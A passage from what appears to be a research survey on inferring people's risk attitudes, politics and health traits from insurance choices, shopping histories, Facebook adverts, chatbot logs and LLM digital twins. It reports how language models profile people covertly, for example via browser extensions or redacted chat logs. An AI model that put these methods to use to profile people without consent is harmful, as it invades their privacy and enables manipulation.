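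Amy Finkelstein, one of the researchers, told MIT News that people could legitimately read the 30% as evidence that many people have a fairly general attitude to risk, and also as evidence that context matters a great deal for most people. In practice, records of one hedge help an observer to predict very similar hedges, and even then the observer should compare people with one another instead of carrying over an exact γ.

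Cohen and Einav found that car-insurance customers who bought extra cover for their stereo, windscreen or towing were 2 to 4 percentage points more likely to choose the low deductible. But when Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum compared households' deductibles for car and home insurance in *Are Risk Preferences Stable across Contexts?* (2011), they rejected the hypothesis that each household had the same level of risk aversion for both. Many households seemed more cautious about their homes than about their cars.

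Their test assumed that households knew their own chances of a claim and weighed them correctly. Later research found that people exaggerate small chances, which may also explain the mismatch. A household with a single attitude to risk could look inconsistent if it exaggerated some dangers more than others.

### Habit, salespeople and misunderstanding

Customers often keep a hedge without reconsidering it. More than 97% of the Israeli drivers who renewed their policies kept the same deductible. They may simply have let the policy roll over, so the repeated choice is not necessarily strong evidence of a stable preference.

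The Alcoa records suggest how large the effect of inertia can be. The correlation between employees' medical-insurance choices in 2004 and 2005, when the options stayed the same, was 0.85–0.9. Between 2003 and 2004, when the company replaced the options and employees had to choose again, it was only 0.2. Einav and colleagues attribute the high figure to inertia, though some of the difference may come from the new options, which had five levels of cover instead of three.

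An AI system that counted every renewal as a new decision would therefore become far too confident. Ten years on the same policy may reflect only one real choice, made when the customer had a different job, income and family. Cohen and Einav mostly studied customers' first policies for this reason, and the American deductible study likewise used only each household's initial choices.

The way a company presents its options can also affect customers' first choices. Over the five years of the Israeli study, fewer and fewer new customers bought the low deductible. Cohen and Einav's model attributed this to falling risk aversion, which it estimated to be about 98% lower among customers who joined in the fifth year than among otherwise similar customers who joined in the first. But the company's executives said that part of the trend occurred because they had gradually directed salespeople to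 focus on the regular deductible.

The change in sales tactics also makes it harder to tell how well a customer file predicts risk aversion. Customers' recorded characteristics and year of joining together accounted for nearly half of the variation in the study's estimates of risk aversion (on a logarithmic scale). But the year was one of the strongest predictors, and it may have reflected what salespeople were doing more than what customers wanted. Personal characteristics had smaller effects. For example, estimated risk aversion was about 20% higher for women than for men and was lowest at around age 48.

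Misunderstanding can make people look cautious too. In *Health Insurance for "Humans"* (2015), Handel and Kolstad combined a large company's records of employees' medical-plan choices with a survey of what the employees knew about the plans. Many knew little about the cheaper, high-deductible plan or expected it to involve a lot of paperwork. These employees may pay extra for the more generous plan even if they don't much mind financial risk. When Handel and Kolstad accounted for these knowledge gaps and expected hassles, their estimates of risk aversion fell.

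People's preferences are particularly hard to infer from their medical insurance choices. Barseghyan and colleagues note in their 2018 survey that studies of medical insurance seldom make risk preferences their main subject, and suggest this is because the estimates are so hard to get right. Plans can differ in which doctors they cover as well as in cost. Einav and colleagues avoided that problem by leaving out the roughly one in ten employees who had joined a health maintenance organization, a type of plan for which they lacked data on medical spending and prices.

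A few factual questions, like those in Handel and Kolstad's survey, can show whether someone understood the alternatives to their plan, which a record of the plan alone cannot. A conversational AI system could ask such questions before drawing any conclusion about a person's caution, whereas a system that only reads purchase records has no comparable check.

### Protecting one's health

When people protect their health directly, they usually give up time, comfort or company instead of paying a premium. Staying at home in the early months of the Covid-19 pandemic was a hedge of this kind.

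In *Polarization and Public Health* (2020), Allcott and colleagues used smartphone location data to study who stayed at home in the United States. People in areas with more Republicans reduced their movements less, even after the researchers controlled for local rules, population density, and case and death numbers. In a survey, Republicans also reported less social distancing than Democrats, thought they were in less danger themselves, and expected the pandemic to be less severe.

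This hedge was therefore related to politics, but a difference between groups can be a weak guide to individuals. Suppose a town has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and 60% of the Democrats and 50% of the Republicans stayed at home. An observer who guessed that each person at home was a Democrat would be right only about 55% of the time.

The hedge is even less reliable evidence of how much people valued their health, because those who went out may have believed the danger was slight. Two neighbours who cared equally about their health could have acted differently because they listened to different politicians and news channels.

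Staying at home also protected other people, so someone with little fear for themselves could stay in out of concern for an elderly relative. Others could not stay in because of their jobs. Asking people how dangerous they think the virus is would help to separate their beliefs from their priorities, as it did in the survey by Allcott and colleagues. To work out how each person weighed the tradeoff, an observer would also need to know what they had to give up by staying in and whom they were trying to protect.

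## Predicting politics, health and other traits from purchases, adverts and chat logs

Few observers hold insurance or pension records, but many more have access to records of ordinary behaviour, such as past shop orders, the adverts in someone's Facebook feed or months of chatbot conversations. These records contain some hedges among everything else people do. Researchers have mostly used the records to predict labels such as gender, political party or illness, without trying to work out why people made particular choices.

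In the influential early paper *Private Traits and Attributes Are Predictable from Digital Records of Human Behavior* (2013), Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel predicted the personal attributes of about 58,000 people from their Facebook Likes. The AUC (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) was 0.93 for gender and 0.73 for cigarette use, according to *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories* (Berke, Pentland and colleagues, 2025). But a Like isn't a hedge, because it doesn't protect people against anything or, unlike a purchase, require them to give anything up.

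### What Amazon orders reveal

Berke and colleagues used the order histories of 4,248 American Amazon customers, who agreed to share them and answered a survey about themselves. The histories contained 1.8 million purchases in 1,619 product categories, and the median customer made 291 purchases.

For each category, the researchers recorded only whether the customer had ever bought anything in it, ignoring prices, dates and quantities. They also marked categories as men's or women's when the product title contained one of those words, and sorted books by subject.

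For each trait, they trained a separate model on 80% of the customers and tested it on the rest. The model, a support vector machine, looks for a boundary that separates the purchase histories of people with the trait from those of people without it. The table shows the AUC for all the customers tested, and for those among them who lived alone and didn't share their Amazon account:

| Trait | All customers | Living alone, account not shared |
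|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Male | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Aged 55 or older | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Aged 18–34 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Aged 35–54 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Black | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| White | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Asian | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Cigarettes | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Marijuana | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Alcohol | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Diabetes | 0.61 | 0.82 |

The diabetes score rises so much partly because of how the survey worded the question. Customers had to answer yes if they, anyone in their household or anyone sharing their account had diabetes. A woman whose husband has diabetes would count as a yes, even if he buys his supplies at a pharmacy and her order history shows no sign of the illness. When a customer lives alone and doesn't share the account, the answer and the purchases almost certainly belong to the same person. The researchers didn't retrain the model for this comparison, so the improvement comes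 entirely from testing it on different people.

But the AUC of 0.82 is uncertain. Only 61 of the 898 customers who lived alone and didn't share an account reported diabetes, and about a fifth of them, roughly 12 people, would have been in the test group. With so few cases, chance could easily move the AUC by 0.1 in either direction. The survey asked about marijuana in the same way, yet the score for marijuana was lower among people living alone.

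### Strong clues, weak clues and accidents

To find out which purchases mattered most, Berke and colleagues fitted a simpler model that gives each category an odds ratio. This is the factor by which buying something in the category multiplies the odds that a customer has the trait, if their other purchases stay the same. Sharps containers, the boxes in which people dispose of used needles, had an odds ratio of 7.45 for diabetes. About 12% of the customers reported diabetes in their household. If a customer's other purchases suggested a 12% chance, buying a sharps container would raise the estimate to about 51%.

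Buying a sharps container is a strong sign of diabetes, because people who inject insulin need somewhere to put their needles and most other people don't. Ashtrays are a similarly strong sign of cigarette smoking (odds ratio 18), as are rolling papers of marijuana use (odds ratio 34). But people who manage diabetes with tablets don't need a sharps container, so a model that relied on this sign alone would miss many people with diabetes.

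Most purchases are much weaker clues. Berke and colleagues found few dominant clues to age, gender or race. Their models predicted these traits by combining many small differences in what people buy. For example, customers who buy pickles or trampolines are more likely than others to be White.

Some apparent clues are probably coincidences. The strongest clue for diabetes was a shower cap, with an odds ratio of 8.5, and animal muzzles and garden tool sets ranked close behind the sharps container. With 1,619 product categories and only 516 customers reporting diabetes, a few products are bound to look informative by chance. The simpler model had an AUC of only 0.57 for diabetes, so a high odds ratio is weak evidence unless there is another reason to believe the link.

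A few of the purchases that helped predict traits were hedges. Buying a blood oxygen monitor suggested that a customer was 55 or older, buying condoms suggested that the customer was male, and buying a survival kit suggested that the customer was not between 18 and 34. The models treated these purchases like any others, such as pickles. They had no information about what customers paid or how likely customers thought an illness or emergency was, so they couldn't estimate how much anyone would give up for safety.

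Berke and colleagues consider their scores a lower bound on what a large company could achieve. They tested this by giving the models only some of the categories. A random 15% of the categories gave an AUC above 0.8 for gender, but the scores for diabetes and race were still rising when the models had every category. Book purchases alone barely predicted diabetes (AUC 0.53). A retailer with millions of customers could probably predict such traits better, though Berke and colleagues have no evidence that Amazon uses purchases to infer people's health.

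### Politics in the shopping basket

Bertrand and Kamenica (2018), in *Coming Apart?*, had already used a similar method to measure how much groups of Americans differed. They measured how often a program could correctly guess which of two groups a person belonged to from market-research surveys, which asked whether people had bought, used or owned each of more than 7,000 products and brands. In the revised version, Bertrand and Kamenica (2020) report that the program could tell liberals from conservatives slightly more than 70% of the time, with little change between 1994 and 2009.

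The researchers used equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, so guessing at random would have been right 50% of the time. They left out everyone who described themselves as "middle of the road", so the task would be harder in a real population, which includes many such people.

The program needed many answers to do this well, because no single habit reliably predicts ideology. Liberals were more likely to drink alcohol and go to Starbucks, while conservatives were more likely to go fishing and eat at Arby's. In 2009 the most informative television programme was *The O'Reilly Factor*, a conservative talk show. Knowing whether someone watched it made it possible to guess their ideology correctly 57% of the time, and knowing all the programmes they watched raised this to 71%.

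The survey was a much better guide to income. Purchases distinguished people in the top quarter of household incomes from those in the bottom quarter 85–89% of the time. Some of the most informative purchases were hedges. One was membership of the AAA, an American motoring club whose members pay an annual fee so that they can get roadside help if their car breaks down. In 2004, knowing only whether someone was a member was enough to guess their income group correctly 62% of the time. For passenger air bags the figure was 69%.

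Richer people don't necessarily care more about safety. They are more likely to own a car, and more likely to own a new one with air bags, and the membership fee matters less to them. Bertrand and Kamenica make the same point about dishwashers, since people without one presumably can't afford it or have no room for it, and few prefer to wash up by hand. A hedge can therefore predict a trait well for reasons that have little to do with how the buyer weighs money against safety.

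### Politics in online conversations

Language models can predict such traits from text without training on labelled examples, because they have already learned which opinions and tastes tend to go together. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this with writing from two American websites.

On Debate.org, a debating site, 3,511 users had stated on their profiles that they were Republicans or Democrats. Reddit users don't state a party, so the researchers chose 1,992 people who had commented in either a large conservative forum or a large Democratic one and had received more upvotes than downvotes there. They then removed all comments from those two forums and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to guess each person's party from what they had written elsewhere.

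Lee and colleagues report F1, a score that combines two measures. Precision ($P$) is the share of people given a label who really have it, and recall ($R$) is the share of people with the label whom the model finds:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a program flags 150 shoppers as having diabetes, 70 of them correctly, and misses another 30 who have it. Its precision is 70/150, or 47%, and its recall is 70/100, or 70%. Its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.56. Lee and colleagues calculated F1 separately for Republicans and Democrats and averaged the two scores. Guessing would score about 0.5 on that average.

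GPT-4o gave a guess for each text, with a confidence rating from 1 to 5. The researchers then took the majority guess among the texts by each person that had the highest rating:

| Texts used | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| On politics | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| On other topics | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Non-political texts were almost as informative as political ones, and combining several texts improved predictions a lot. On Reddit, where a text was everything a person had written in one forum, the average score for a single non-political text was only 0.61.

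Debates about religion were nearly as revealing as debates about politics, with a score of 0.74, and debates about science and health scored about 0.7. Debates about sport, music, fashion and films revealed less. GPT-4o was most confident about texts containing terms such as "Taylor Swift", which Democrats used more often, and "abortion" and "minimum wage", which both sides used about equally. Counting the last two terms would reveal little, so the model must have relied on what people wrote about these subjects.

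A "non-political" text can be openly political, since the researchers counted a debate about abortion as non-political if its author had filed it under health. GPT-4o still performed well when they removed such material with a stricter filter.

The people in the study were probably easier to classify than most. They had either announced their party or won approval in a partisan forum, and everyone had to be a Republican or a Democrat. But the researchers used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and newer models may do better.

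People may state their preferences in online posts, but they don't reveal them by choosing between options. Someone who argues that a higher minimum wage is worth some lost jobs, for example, has described a tradeoff directly. Lee and colleagues asked the model to assign such arguments to one of two parties, but an observer could also ask it what the writer would give up, and for what.

### Profiles from the adverts people see

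The adverts in people's Facebook feeds can also reveal their traits, even though people don't choose those adverts. In 2022 Facebook's owner, Meta, stopped letting advertisers target people by sensitive interests such as politics, health or religion. But its software decides who sees each advert partly by predicting who will respond, so people with different traits still see different adverts.

Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, examined 435,314 adverts from the feeds of 891 Australian volunteers between 2021 and 2023. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash first wrote a description of each advert. It then predicted the person's traits from each browsing session, with a short explanation, and combined the explanations from all of that person's sessions into one profile.

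The researchers compared these profiles with two ways of guessing from national statistics, without seeing any adverts. The table shows the percentage of people each method classified correctly:

| Trait | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Random draws from the national shares | Most common answer nationally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 75% | 50% | 36% |
| Employment | 62% | 47% | 57% |
| Education | 45% | 27% | 22% |
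| Age (seven brackets) | 41% | 15% | 21% |
| Party (five options) | 40% | 20% | 3% |
| Income (twelve brackets) | 9% | 8% | 9% |

For party, the model was right twice as often as the random draws. But national shares are a poor baseline here, because the 3% in the last column shows that the volunteers were politically very unlike the country as a whole. If only 3% of them gave one of the five answers, at least one of the other four must have accounted for at least 24%. An observer who knew the volunteers' most popular answer could therefore have beaten the random draws without seeing any adverts. The model's average F1 across the five options was also low, at 0.24 compared with 0.16 for the random draws, which suggests that it did badly on some groups.

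Chen and colleagues also asked six people to guess the same traits from the adverts in 100 browsing sessions. On average, the participants identified the right party 25% of the time, while six language models scored between 25% and 32%. The models' main advantage was cost, as the researchers report that the models were 223 times cheaper than people, and they were also 52 times faster. A browser extension such as an ad blocker already has permission to read the pages someone visits, so the extension's owner could use a language model to build profiles without the user noticing.

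The adverts reveal something about a person mainly because advertisers and Facebook have already guessed who will be interested. Even a perfect reading of the adverts would recover those guesses, including any mistakes. A man who sees many adverts for life insurance may be cautious, or he may be the age at which insurers expect people to buy it.

### ChatGPT histories after redaction

Chatbot conversations may be the most personal of these records. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Of 1.24 million messages, 34.5% contained personal information. Most of it was about everyday matters such as work, education and habits, and volunteers rarely stated their age or gender directly.

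Companies and researchers often remove names and other identifying details from chat logs before sharing them. To test whether this works, Zaman and Garimella used Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, to remove every message in which users described their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then used the same model to predict the age, gender and country of 1,057 users from the remaining messages.

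They report weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for the different groups but gives larger groups more weight:

| Trait | Always guessing the largest group | Standard machine-learning model | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age (four brackets) | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Redaction failed because people reveal personal traits through the language they write in, the subjects they raise and the help they ask for. When the model got a user's gender or country right, the first 5% of the messages was typically enough, while age usually took far more.

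The result for country may be less surprising than it looks, because Brazilians mostly wrote in Portuguese, which none of the other three countries uses. It is also unclear whether place names stayed in the messages. The paper's introduction describes removing them, but according to its methods section, the researchers used their search for names only to measure how much people disclosed. If the names remained, they may often have made the country easy for the model to predict.

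The weighted average also hides large differences between groups. For gender, F1 was 0.84 for men and 0.61 for women. The overall score is closer to the men's because two-thirds of the users were men. The model correctly identified 89% of the men but only half of the women, and labelled 165 of the 360 women as men. Its overall accuracy was about 76%, compared with 66% for labelling every user a man.

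Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations for its guesses and found four recurring stereotypes. The model associated technical subjects with men, advanced technical skill with Western countries, fluent English with the United States, and an interest in new things with youth. It failed to identify about a quarter of the Nigerians and nearly half of the Pakistanis, often placing them in the United States or Britain. It correctly identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. For example, it put older people who discussed 3D modelling software into a younger group.

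The explanations alone would be weak evidence, because a language model's explanation doesn't always match what produced its answer, but the errors also fit the stereotypes. These errors mean that redaction protects people unevenly. A young male programmer is easy to identify, while an older woman who does the same work is likely to get the wrong label and may then see prices, adverts or advice meant for somebody else.

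### Voting and other traits across four kinds of record

In India, 212 of the volunteers also donated their Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing histories, and answered more questions about themselves. Zaman and Garimella could therefore compare four records of the same people. The table gives weighted F1 for each:

| Trait | ChatGPT | Google searches | YouTube searches | YouTube viewing |
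|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting preference | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Age | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Education | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Income | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Gender | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The model guessed people's votes best from their ChatGPT conversations, perhaps because people explain their circumstances and opinions more fully in a conversation than in a search box. It was still often wrong, with a score of 0.52, even though it had only three options for the 2024 general election (the ruling party, the main opposition and any other party). The American results from Debate.org and Reddit were better, but the model there chose between two parties, and many of the users were committed partisans.

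The gender scores look high mainly because 174 of the 212 people were men. Predicting that everyone was a man would give a weighted F1 of about 0.74.

Searches revealed more about people's income and religion than conversations did. A search for temple opening times or luxury property is short and direct, whereas a chat history spreads such clues over many subjects. Zaman and Garimella tested each record separately, but an advertiser with access to several could combine them.

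### From labels to tradeoffs

All the scores so far in this section measure trait prediction. The Google Maps route model, which has 360 million parameters and was built from 110 million trips, is the only large system here that recovered tradeoffs. Rawat and Rust believe it is the largest published real-world use of inverse reinforcement learning.

However, Google designed it for travellers in general, and an average tradeoff may not match anyone's. Suppose a motorway takes 20 minutes but has a one-in-ten chance of a 40-minute jam, so that it takes 24 minutes on average. A quieter road always takes 26. Drivers who choose the quiet road are hedging, because they give up two minutes on average to avoid the risk of a jam. If half of all drivers would give up as much as four minutes for this certainty and the other half would give up none, the average is two minutes. A model based only on this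 average would rate the two roads as equally good for everyone, although half the drivers prefer the quiet road and half prefer the motorway.

A single trip on the quiet road wouldn't show which kind of driver someone is. They may like the view, or they may have followed the app's suggestion without considering the motorway. An observer who saw the same driver make many trips, on days with different delays and distances, could start from the population's preferences and revise the estimate for that driver after each choice. Google's improvement in route quality doesn't show how well this would work.

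Judging by the Alcoa records, predicting someone's traits and assuming they have the tradeoffs typical of people with those traits would probably be a poor way to estimate their caution about money. Employees' demographics accounted for less than 5% of the variation in each of their insurance choices, even though the demographic data came from the company's files. Traits guessed from shopping or chat logs would contain errors, so they would normally predict these choices even less well.

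Political labels may be more useful for tradeoffs that the parties openly disagree about, such as lower taxes versus more public services. A health label mostly reveals what a person needs. Someone with diabetes has good reason to buy generous medical insurance even if they don't mind financial risk. A company that inferred caution from the insurance alone could therefore be wrong, and learning about the diabetes would give it a reason to lower its estimate of that person's caution.

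## Language-model simulations of individual people

A digital twin is a language model meant to answer as one real person would. It predicts that person's choices directly, whereas an observer who knows only someone's party or income still has to guess how they will choose. A good enough twin could predict someone's hedges without anyone having to estimate γ. Researchers have mostly tested twins on surveys, personality scales and short experiments, which include only a few choices that resemble hedges.

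### What a twin has to beat

Most simulations of individual people need no special training. Researchers put a person's past answers or an interview transcript into a language model's prompt, add a question whose answer they have withheld, and compare the model's answer with the person's. The results show that a simulation captures something about the individual only if it is more accurate than both the most common answer in the population and the same model's answer without information about the person.

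*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known simulations of individual people. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on society. The participants also filled in surveys and played games for money, then repeated the surveys and games two weeks later.

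The first version of the study used GPT-4o and became known for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure is the twins' accuracy divided by the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers two weeks later, not the share of answers the twins got right. The adjustment allows for people's inconsistency, but it raises every score, including those of methods that ignore the individual.

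In late 2026 Park and colleagues reran the study with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows its accuracy on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and the same scores divided by people's own consistency:

| Source of the guess | Accuracy | Scaled by people's consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
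| Twin given demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin given other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Twin given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin given both | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A scaled score of 85% is less impressive given that always choosing the most common answer earns 75%. Still, the interviews and surveys clearly helped. Twins given both closed about two-thirds of the gap between the most-common-answer score and people's own consistency, while demographics alone added almost nothing.

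Some of this success came from answers that people had more or less given already in their interviews. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that closely matched the interview questions, but the interviews still stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. When the researchers deleted 80% of each transcript, the twins' accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

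Three of the researchers later founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, but they had already designed the study and collected the data.

### Nineteen studies with new questions

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave twins a harder test. They invited American volunteers who had each already answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning, economic preferences and shopping choices to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to misinformation. They then had GPT-4.1, acting as each person's twin, answer the same questions.

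They measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, for example, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833. They also calculated the correlation across people for each question, which shows whether twins can tell who will give higher answers than whom. The averages cover up to 164 outcomes:

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
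|---|---|---|
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All the earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Hundreds of answers about someone's personality and preferences improved accuracy by only 0.014 over a model given no information about them, and by almost nothing over one given only their demographics. The answers improved the correlation more, but a correlation of about 0.20 accounts for only 4% of the variation between people.

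Peng and colleagues explain how the correlation can improve while accuracy hardly changes. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Twins based on demographics might answer 3 for both. Twins with more information might answer 3 and 5, which ranks them correctly but is still one point off for each person. Such twins could help an advertiser decide whom to contact first, but they would be a poor basis for choosing someone's insurance.

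The researchers also identified five ways in which the twins distorted people's answers:

1. Insufficient individuation: the twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.
2. Stereotyping: a twin with all the earlier answers was closer, on average, to a twin with only demographics than to the real person.
3. Representation bias: twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
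4. Ideological bias: twins trusted other people more than their humans did, and were more accepting of hiring algorithms.
5. Hyper-rationality: twins knew too many facts and chose too sensibly.

The last distortion matters for hedges because the options on offer affect what real customers choose. Many people are drawn to an option because it is in the middle, which psychologists call the compromise effect. The twins didn't reproduce this effect, so a twin might mispredict which of three deductibles someone would pick, even if it estimated their caution well.

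Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better than GPT-4.1. Part of the problem seems to be the information the models are given. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional machine-learning program on the same personal data plus up to 650 other people's answers to the question it had to predict, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. The program needed answers from about 180 of those people to match the twins, which have the advantage that they can be used on a new question before anybody has answered it.

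### Why some twins do better

A twin's success depends heavily on how closely the new questions resemble the old ones. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 other questions from the same survey. The best correlation was 0.59, about three times the figure in the mega-study. The open model Qwen 3 was about 65% accurate with no personal information and 76% accurate with all the available answers.

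But only about seven of the 183 questions concerned attitudes, values or personality, and about 11 concerned health. Many of the others were about work, housing, income or migration, where one fact about a person often implies another. Someone's job and working hours are a good guide to their pay but a much weaker guide to how much they would give up for security.

More data improved accuracy most on questions where the individual's answer differed from the usual one. On the hardest third of the questions, twins given all the data were 8.6 percentage points more accurate than twins given only demographics, compared with 2.2 points on the easiest third. An observer who wants to know how someone differs from other people should therefore look at the hard questions separately.

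*Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (November 2026) divides each person's survey answers into profiles of their background, their way of approaching choices, and their preferences and priorities. It reports that these profiles made digital twins based on two small GPT-5.4 models modestly more accurate than the raw answers did. The last two profiles resemble the split between planning and goals. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot settle that split, so better predictions don't prove that the model has made it correctly.

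*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) tested its system on people and products that were new to it. The evidence supports using the system for both, but only within a pricing task. It is still unknown whether a digital twin that has learned what someone will pay for groceries can predict which insurance they will choose.

### Low error without individual insight

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (November 2026) shows how an average can hide a failure to recognise individuals. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues gave four language models the Facebook posts of 125 people and asked the models to complete a personality questionnaire as each person would. They then compared the resulting scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, with the people's own.

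GPT-4's estimates of people's openness to new ideas and experiences were off by 0.50 on average, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from a large reference population. The posts may not explain this improvement, since two of the other models had an error of only 0.47 when they saw no posts at all. Most of these Facebook users were very open, with a median score of 4.25, so a model could do well on average by describing nearly everyone that way. GPT-4's error was about 0.2 for the quarter of people with the highest scores and about 1.1 for the quarter with the lowest.

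The models in this study are old, and Di Cursi and colleagues found a few cases where the posts helped across more of the range. Their method is useful for newer models too, because a twin that works only for typical people provides little information beyond a population average.

The way researchers calculate a correlation can also exaggerate how well digital twins match the people they simulate. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, used the same set of volunteers as the mega-study and found accuracies of 68–72% across six models. The correlations were medium to large when they compared one person's answers to several questions with the twin's, but most were below 0.30 when they compared many people's answers to a single question with their twins'.

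The first comparison is easier because people share so many opinions. Nearly everyone rates honesty above cruelty, for example, so a twin that does the same will match almost anyone. Only the second comparison tests whether the twin's answers reflect how one person differs from others.

### Risk, health and politics

The economic games in Park and colleagues' study involved real money. In one of them, a trust game, the first player decides how much money to send to a second player, who receives a multiple of that amount and can return as much of it as they like. Keeping some money back is a partial hedge against a partner who returns nothing.

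Interviews and surveys did not make the twins more accurate in these games. Averaged over five games, with choices on a scale from 0 to 1, twins given interviews and surveys had an error of 0.29, compared with 0.27 for twins given only demographics and 0.28 for predicting the sample average for everyone. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their original choices by 0.21. An open model that the researchers trained on other participants' choices reduced the error to 0.24, but did so by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

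Claude Opus 5.5 was also too rational in the games, usually erring toward earning the most money, and the interviews didn't correct this. Park and colleagues suggest supplementing what people say about themselves with records of what they do. That would fit the laboratory evidence, in which people's past choices were the most useful guide to their preferences.

Zhang and Ma's study has the clearest test on a health hedge, using an imaginary decision about whether to accept a vaccine. Many people refuse such vaccines because they would rather risk harm by doing nothing than a smaller harm by acting, a tendency called omission bias. About 45% of people typically refuse, but the twins from five models refuse only 0.2% to 9.4% of the time. Even if every twin that refused belonged to a person who also refused, the models would predict only 55% to 64% of people's choices correctly.

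People also tend to choose differently depending on whether the same outcomes are described as gains or losses. Twins from the DeepSeek models were equally cautious either way, even those from the newest model, DeepSeek V4-Flash, which reproduced 11 of the 16 psychological effects that Zhang and Ma examined, compared with five to seven for the other models.

For politics, the results depend on how much information the model has about the person. In the mega-study, correlations were lower on political questions than on others. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, reports that AI estimates of public opinion tend to represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones and to understate disagreement, though its summary covers groups, not twins of individuals. Park and colleagues found almost no partisan lean in their late-2026 twins. The gap in accuracy between ideological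 groups was 7.9 percentage points with demographics alone. With interviews and surveys it was 5.2 points, the same as the gap in those groups' own consistency.

### Do people recognise their own values?

Another way to check an inference is to show it to the person it describes. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) interviewed 20 people who had texted a chatbot for a month, sending an average of about 159 messages each. Participants saw the topics and values an AI system had extracted from their chats, answers it had written on their behalf, and its explanations. By the end, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values.

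The system was less convincing when it completed a 57-item questionnaire about values for each person, as its answers matched the person's own only moderately. It tended to overestimate how much people cared about thinking and acting independently and underestimate how much they cared about tradition. Some participants complained that it read too much into things they happened to mention.

People can recognise themselves in a description that would fit almost anyone, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. "You value your independence but care what your friends think" sounds personal, but most people would agree with it. In 1948, Bertram Forer gave a class of students identical personality descriptions, and most of them rated theirs as highly accurate. A chatbot can also repeat details that the person told it, which makes a weak inference sound well informed.

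*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello et al., 2026) shows how little such ratings can reveal. The 33 participants had 20 short conversations with a chatbot, then filled in a standard personality questionnaire. They rated the two profiles as equally accurate, at about 4 out of 5. Yet the correlations between the profiles were only 0.38 to 0.58, depending on the trait, so at least one of the profiles must often have been wrong.

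Asking people for their view before they see the result is a better test. Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) did this in *Value Faces* with 18 people, who contributed 79 chat logs from apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. Each log covered one relationship or group. A language model rated how strongly the person expressed ten values, such as security, achievement and tradition, in each log. Before seeing any ratings, participants recorded how they thought the values they expressed differed between relationships.

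Participants' reports agreed with the system's results more often than chance would predict, with an odds ratio of 1.78. If guessing would be right half the time, that equals about 64% accuracy. Flattery can't explain the agreement, because participants had nothing to be flattered by when they answered. But the agreement shows only that the system and the participants identified similar differences in how the participants came across, which may differ from how they act. For example, someone can express a strong concern for security in every conversation and still refuse to pay for a lower deductible.

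The study also found that people express different values to different audiences. When a program used only the value ratings to identify which relationship a conversation came from, its odds of being right were twice those of guessing. For someone with four chat logs of equal length, it would be right 40% of the time instead of 25%. An observer with only one of those logs, such as a person's messages to their boss, could therefore mistake the demands of that relationship for what the person cares about most.

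## Experiments and market evidence on influencing people through inferred values

A company that infers from someone's insurance that they are cautious could send them accurate burglary figures, expecting a cautious person to act on them. It could also frighten them with misleading figures, or charge them more without trying to change their opinions.

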